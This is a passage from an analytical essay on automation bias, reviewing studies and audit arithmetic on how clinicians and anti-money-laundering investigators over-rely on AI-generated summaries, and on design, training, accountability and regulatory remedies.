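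Specialists may benefit more from explanations because they can compare the stated reasons with what they see. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a benefit from explanations modelled on dermatologists' own reasoning. The earlier *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses compared with conventional AI. The increase in trust is an improvement only if the dermatologists trusted the system too little before.

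### A simpler score

Some changes try to make people follow the AI more. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 professional loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or reject simplified versions of real loan applications. Some saw the AI's estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying on time. Others learned only whether the estimate was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, and one group had no AI.

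Withholding information can help people who give the AI too little weight. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, which makes approving the loan the better decision. A loan officer who sees "60%" dislikes something about the application and rejects it. If she sees only "above 50%", the chance could also be 90%, so she gives the message more weight and approves the loan.

Specialists who saw the 50% threshold made the right decision 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the full estimate, and 6 points more often than those without AI. They were also about 7% faster than the group with the full estimate. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted from their theory that 50% would be roughly the best threshold.

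The threshold was 50% because the experiment paid the same for a correct approval as for a correct rejection. With an AML alert, the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. If missing a launderer is nine times as bad as investigating an innocent customer, the bank should investigate whenever the chance of laundering is above 1 in 10. Telling an investigator that the chance is "below 50%" would be dangerous because it could lead them to dismiss alerts they should investigate.

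The specialists in the experiment also could not improve on the AI's estimate by reading an application themselves, so the best they could do was follow it. An investigator checks a summary because the file may contain something the model missed, and a design that makes her follow the model more readily could make her less likely to find it. This change suits the OCBC system's risk scores better than it suits summaries, and it suits those scores only if the bank knows that its analysts are overruling good ones.

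### How close the tests come to a flawed summary

These tests differ in who took part, what they reviewed and whether the AI made mistakes.

| Change | Tried on professionals | Tried on summaries | Tried with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | No | No, on short answers | Yes, planted |
| AI explanation of an answer | No | No, on short answers | Yes, planted |
| Source links | Yes | Yes | Only the model's own errors |
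| Highlighting in the source | Two reviewers, otherwise law students | Yes | Not with the law students |
| Facts without a recommendation | Yes | Yes, of a spoken report | No |
| Explanation of a diagnosis | Yes, and on the public | No | Yes, the model's own errors |
| Threshold instead of a score | Yes | No | Yes, the model's own errors |

None of these studies combined professionals, summaries and planted errors, so none measures the rate of over-reliance among the people who will use these interfaces. Scout is the closest match in users and task, but its trial scored the finished work and did not count the errors participants caught. The experiment by Irons and colleagues has the clearest results on catching errors, but its participants were members of the public reading about animals.

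Hospitals currently have better grounds for adding links or passages than for adding AI explanations. Links and passages lead back to the record, and in these tests they saved time or at least did not prevent time savings. Explanations also saved time, but they more than doubled the estimated share of wrong answers that people accepted. Physicians might resist them better than the public did, though the evidence for this comes from diagnoses rather than summaries.

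For a bank, a payment that the AI summary omits is the harder problem, and a marked-up transaction list is the only one of these designs that would show it. Investigators might still miss it, because after reading forty marked payments that fit a seasonal tile business, they could easily skim the unmarked ones in between. A bank could test this by leaving a decisive payment unmarked in some closed cases and counting how many of its investigators notice it.

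## Training, work rules and audits

A marked-up transaction list helps only if the investigator reads it, so banks and hospitals also need rules for how people work. Researchers have tested a few, including making people judge a case before they see the AI's answer, warning them about errors and holding them accountable. Others, such as audits against the source record and protected time for review, are mostly recommendations so far.

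### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Hospitals used it before AI, for example by having doctors explicitly rule out an alternative or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested different ways of presenting an AI's suggestions, using a simulated AI and 199 American adults. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

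| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | With forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant followed the AI | 64% | 48% | – |
| Participant picked the right one | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The three forcing methods reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. When the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The methods did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a delay.

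Forcing made no difference to average accuracy across all the meals (57% against 56%), so people must have lost some of the benefit of the AI's correct answers, roughly five points by these figures.

Participants tended to give slightly lower ratings to the designs that protected them best. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, they gave forcing designs an average of 3.62 and immediate suggestions 3.78, which is not a significant difference. Both scored well above having no AI. But the whole task took about 15 minutes, and a doctor might be less patient with a forced pause before every note.

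Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether 70 American physicians did better when they saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before or after judging a written case themselves. One group saw the analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing it. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). Judging first added 57 seconds to the roughly ten and a half minutes spent per case, which could also be due to chance.

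This doesn't count against judging first as a safeguard, because the researchers planted no errors and the model alone scored at least as well as the physicians. A physician loses little by following advice that good. In the group that judged first, seeing the AI's advice raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

In the transcripts, the physician's answer also seemed to influence the model's analysis, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering that answer. Likewise, an investigator who types "probably a seasonal business" into the tool before asking for a summary may get one that repeats her own opinion. She should record that opinion somewhere the model can't read.

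Forcing can also mean asking people questions about a longer AI text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people in Britain and the United States review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and a second had to work out what would happen if one step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

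People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only against the what-if group, not against people who answered no questions. According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the what-if group accepted the most faulty drafts.

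The paper gives weak support for adding assumption questions to a review screen, because it leaves the direction of their effect unclear. A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to show that the questions more than halved the odds of correct feedback, but the sign is probably wrong. The same analysis shows people as more accurate on the faulty drafts than on the sound ones, while the raw results show the opposite. Both results make sense if the analysis modelled the odds of incorrect feedback, in which case the assumption questions did help compared with no questions.

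Forcing may even worsen automation bias, as it did in work cited by *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions.

### Reading the record before the summary

An investigator has to read the customer's file before she can form a judgment without the AI summary. Some evidence suggests that reading first helps. Summaries swayed the shoppers in Wang's study less when the shoppers had already read the reviews, and Google's security analysts, who read the incident record first, often corrected the AI's facts. Trainee family doctors in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, described forming their own view and then using a language model to challenge it, though the interviews did not test whether this protected them from the AI's errors.

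The drawback is time. Reading the tile importer's file might take 40 minutes and writing up the case 20, while reading and editing an AI summary might take 5.

| Way of working | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 60 minutes |
| Summary only | 5 minutes |
| File first, then summary | 45 minutes |
| File first in one case out of five | 13 minutes |

Reading the file every time would take 40 of the 55 minutes that the summary could save, or 73%. The actual share depends on how much of the job is reading. Google's analysts had to read the record with or without a draft, and the drafts saved them little or no time.

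If investigators read the file before the summary in a random fifth of cases, they would keep most of the time the summaries save. This would directly protect only those cases, but it would also show investigators what the summaries leave out.

A quicker version is for people to write down what they expect before reading the AI's text. The investigator could read the customer profile and note that a tile importer should be paying tile makers, shippers and customs before opening the summary. She would still have to look at the transaction list to find the $48,000, but she would know what didn't belong there. The doctor could write two lines after the visit, one on the knee and one on current medication ("none"), before opening the scribe's draft. The metformin in the draft would then contradict her note. Nobody appears to have tested either habit on flawed summaries.

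Writing those two lines could also help the doctor remember enough to check the note. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so clinicians who rely on scribes may recall less about their patients. If so, a scribe weakens the doctor's memory, which is her main defence against the scribe's mistakes, particularly when she signs the notes several days later.

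### Training and warnings

Courses in AI are popular with hospitals because they don't require changes to software or schedules. The evidence that they prevent over-reliance is poor. Physicians in Qazi's study followed wrong recommendations after 20 hours of training, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which prompting doctors at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

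Lyell and colleagues told all the students in their study to check the prescribing alerts, but most still missed the unsafe drug when the alerts were wrong. Because every student got this warning, its effect is unknown. The instructions were also mixed, because they called the alerts "highly accurate" while telling students to check them. The introductory video showed the alerts working correctly, and nothing told the students which kinds of error the system could miss.

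In the studies that Blanchard reviewed, more specific warnings seemed to work better. This is a reason to show staff real mistakes from their own tool rather than teach them how language models work.

After its study of hospital course summaries, NYU Langone linked every fact in a summary to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. William Small, who led the study, said education and real-time decision support were also priorities. He wants users to know what types of error the AI makes and that its output can be convincing. NYU also plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians get the tool, to measure the quality of their notes and the time they take. The trial should show whether the whole package is worthwhile, but it won't separate the effect of the training from that of the links.

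A hospital could cheaply test whether showing clinicians examples of AI errors helps them catch errors. It would show half of its clinicians ten real mistakes, then give everyone the same drafts with planted errors, some like the examples and some of other kinds. If the trained group caught more invented drugs but fewer missing test results than the untrained group, the examples would have redirected their attention without making them more careful overall.

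### Does accountability make people check?

The few experiments on accountability disagree: imposing it increased vigilance in two of the three in Goddard's review, but not in the third.

A model by Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests why the effect might vary. The earlier inequality asked whether a check is worth making. Lijo asks how long a sensible person keeps checking. Suppose a share *q* of summaries contain an error, an error that is there takes *k* minutes to find on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *L* minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while it is likely to save more than a minute. That stops being true when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to

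*t* = *k* ÷ (*L* − *R*)

If the error rate is below *t*, she doesn't check. Otherwise she checks for *k* × ln(*q* ÷ *t*) minutes and lets errors through at rate *t*.

Holding someone accountable raises *L* for that person. The table is based on the assumptions that 5% of summaries are wrong and that an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix.

| Loss the reader feels | Time spent checking | Summaries with a missed error |
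|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | None | 5.0% |
| 200 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 2.6% |
| 600 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 0.8% |

These predictions assume a reader who knows the true error rate and searches steadily, so real people will differ. But they show that mild accountability may have no effect, because the loss has to be large enough to make the first minute of checking worthwhile.

Making a reader feel responsible is not always enough to get her to check for omissions. If a missing payment takes 40 minutes to find on average, *t* rises to 6.8% even for a reader who feels the full 600-minute loss. If 5% of summaries are wrong, which is below *t*, she still has no reason to start looking. A bank that wants her to find the used-car exporter would do better to shorten the search or give her time for it than to remind her that she is responsible.

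### What the guidance asks of the person who signs

Health authorities have mostly relied on clinician responsibility as their safeguard. In *Regulating the drafting fiction* (October 2026), Atiku analysed 74 official documents in English, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes. In those 13, the central protection is verification by the clinician, but its definition varies.

An Australian institute wants clinicians to confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete". A Welsh health board warns that "does" can become "does not". Ontario's privacy commissioner wants the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. Such a block can make a clinician mark the text as reviewed, but she could still do so without comparing it with the recording.

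Few of the documents state how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should make time for it. They also don't specify whether the clinician should check the note against her memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's account, so she could satisfy a duty to "review" the draft just by rereading it. The documents rarely explain when a mistake in a note must be reported as an incident.

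Atiku coded all the documents alone and removed 344 of his original 714 labels when he rechecked them, so any count of how many documents mention a topic may be unreliable. The finding about verification is easier to trust because it rests on quoted passages.

He calls the arrangement a "drafting fiction" in which everyone treats the machine's text as a draft until a clinician's signature makes it a professional record. He considers this useful but fragile. If the review is rushed, the signature shifts the blame to the clinician without making the note safer.

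### Europe's duty to stay aware

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. A system can count as high-risk because product-safety law covers it or because its use is on a list of sensitive areas, so the duty may not apply to every AI scribe or bank summary tool.

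Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital or bank controls workload, staffing and training, which also affect how well people check. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the necessary competence and support. They think courts could read the duty of awareness into that article, although it does not mention automation bias.

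Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some providers to try to meet the duty by just displaying a notice. A line saying "AI can make mistakes, and you may trust it too much" might then count as compliance, but general warnings like this have had little effect in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

Proving a breach would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision doesn't show that automation bias caused it, since the person might have made the same mistake without the AI. A court would need to examine many decisions, some of which have no known right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps showing that someone approved forty summaries in forty minutes, for example, would be evidence that they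 hadn't read the files.

They also raise the opposite risk, that a provider worried about fines might design a system that encourages people to overrule the AI too often. The hospital and its patients would then lose the benefit of correct output.

Defenders of a signature duty can reply that even if it never improves checking, it usefully establishes who is responsible. A patient knows whose note to dispute, the doctor can't refer her to a software company, and somebody has the authority to correct the record. Without a named person, the hospital, the clinician and the company that makes the AI scribe could each blame the others.

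This reply is convincing for clinical notes, where the patient may discover the error. It is weaker for AML, where an investigator is formally accountable but seldom has to answer for a wrongly closed case. Her signature makes her accountable in practice only if the bank looks for the mistakes itself.

### Second checks by software and colleagues

Software can make some of these checks before a person sees the draft. Co-Investigator AI includes a checking agent, and Duke tried an automated checker on Scout's output. The results depend heavily on the checker's instructions, as Fox and colleagues found with scribes' notes.

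An AI checker can also check too little. In an experiment by Lijo, one AI model reviewed briefs that another had drafted from companies' financial filings. The reviewer could choose how many of the nine figures in each brief to verify, and its instructions penalized both checking and missing errors. When Lijo told it that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it actually did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it missed none.

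The automated reviewer was responding sensibly to false information, as an overconfident investigator does. Unlike the investigator, it doesn't get tired, so a bank can require it to check every figure every time.

Omissions remain difficult even then, because the checker may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the summary.

A second human reader helps less than people might expect. Suppose each reader alone catches 60% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But suppose half of the errors are obvious, and each reader has a 90% chance of catching them, while the other half are obscure, and the chance is 30%. Each reader still averages 60%, but together they catch only 75% because they tend to miss the same errors. If each reader relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 40%, the pair catches 64% even when their misses are unrelated, so the bank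 would be paying a second person for a gain of four percentage points over one reader working alone.

The second reader should therefore work differently from the first, for instance by starting with the transaction list and opening the summary only later.

### Planted errors as a test of reviewers

A bank can measure how well its reviewers check AI summaries by inserting known mistakes. It could take closed cases, remove a decisive payment from some of their summaries, and mix the cases into the normal queue. The share of altered summaries that reviewers accept would be their rate of over-reliance. The test would also supply the many decisions with known answers that Laux and Ruschemeier consider necessary to prove automation bias.

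Hospitals need more caution, because a planted error that nobody catches could harm someone. They can plant errors in copies of old charts, or have software remove the error before the note enters the record.

Tests with planted errors are better for judging a system than for judging individuals. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so ranking staff on such figures would mostly reward luck. Pooling 300 planted errors across a department would narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side, or somewhat more because reviewers differ in skill.

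Reviewers who know about the test may check more than they otherwise would. This makes the measured rate look better than their usual performance, but the extra checking is a benefit if the bank keeps testing. Bursts of planted errors with quick feedback could also make reviewers better at finding rare errors, as in the visual-search experiments, though probably with more false alarms.

### How many clean audits are enough

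Planted errors measure the reviewers. To learn how often the tool itself is wrong, someone has to compare a random sample of its summaries with the records. If a share *q* of summaries contain an important error, the chance that *n* of them in a row are clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*, the auditor needs enough clean summaries to bring that chance down to 5%:

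*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3 ÷ *q*

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 40 minutes per file, 299 audits would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. If the audits find one error, the number needed rises to 473. Lijo uses the same formula to calculate when people could reasonably stop checking. In his example with a 600-minute loss, the error rate must be below 0.85%, which requires 352 audits with no errors.

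A tool can fail the test even if its error rate is within the limit. With a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean summaries in a row. A bank would learn more from estimating the error rate and its confidence interval than from recording a pass or a fail.

Atiku cites tests by an English health-service centre which found that the accuracy of AI scribes was "not consistent over time", because suppliers regularly update their algorithms. An audit done before an update therefore provides little evidence of how the tool performs afterwards.

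In AML, a random sample can miss the cases that matter most. In the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 alerts warranted a report, and the summary omitted the decisive fact in five of those 50. If investigators close all five along with the 950 innocent cases, about 0.5% of closed cases are wrong. An audit of 299 closed cases would have a one in five chance of finding no errors. The bank could then correctly claim that fewer than 1% of its closed cases were wrong, while missing a tenth of the customers it should have reported. It should also sample more heavily from closed cases with payments that don't fit the customer's stated business, using the transaction data rather than the summaries to find them.

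### Why the auditor has to open the record

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises only a share *s* of them, she needs more clean audits, about 3 ÷ (*s* × *q*). An auditor who recognises half of the errors needs about 600 clean audits to support a rate below 1%.

An auditor who reads only the summary and the investigator's write-up would find that the tile importer's case makes sense, because the write-up was based on the summary. Her *s* is close to zero for omissions like the one in this case, so the bank would learn nothing about them from any number of clean audits.

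An auditor has to read the transactions or the chart first and decide what a summary should contain before looking at the draft and the signed version. With both versions, she can measure over-reliance without planting errors in the drafts. If 300 drafts contained 15 important errors and nine were still there after review, reviewers accepted 60% of them. She may also find errors that reviewers introduced, which would look like ordinary edits if she compared the final text only with the draft.
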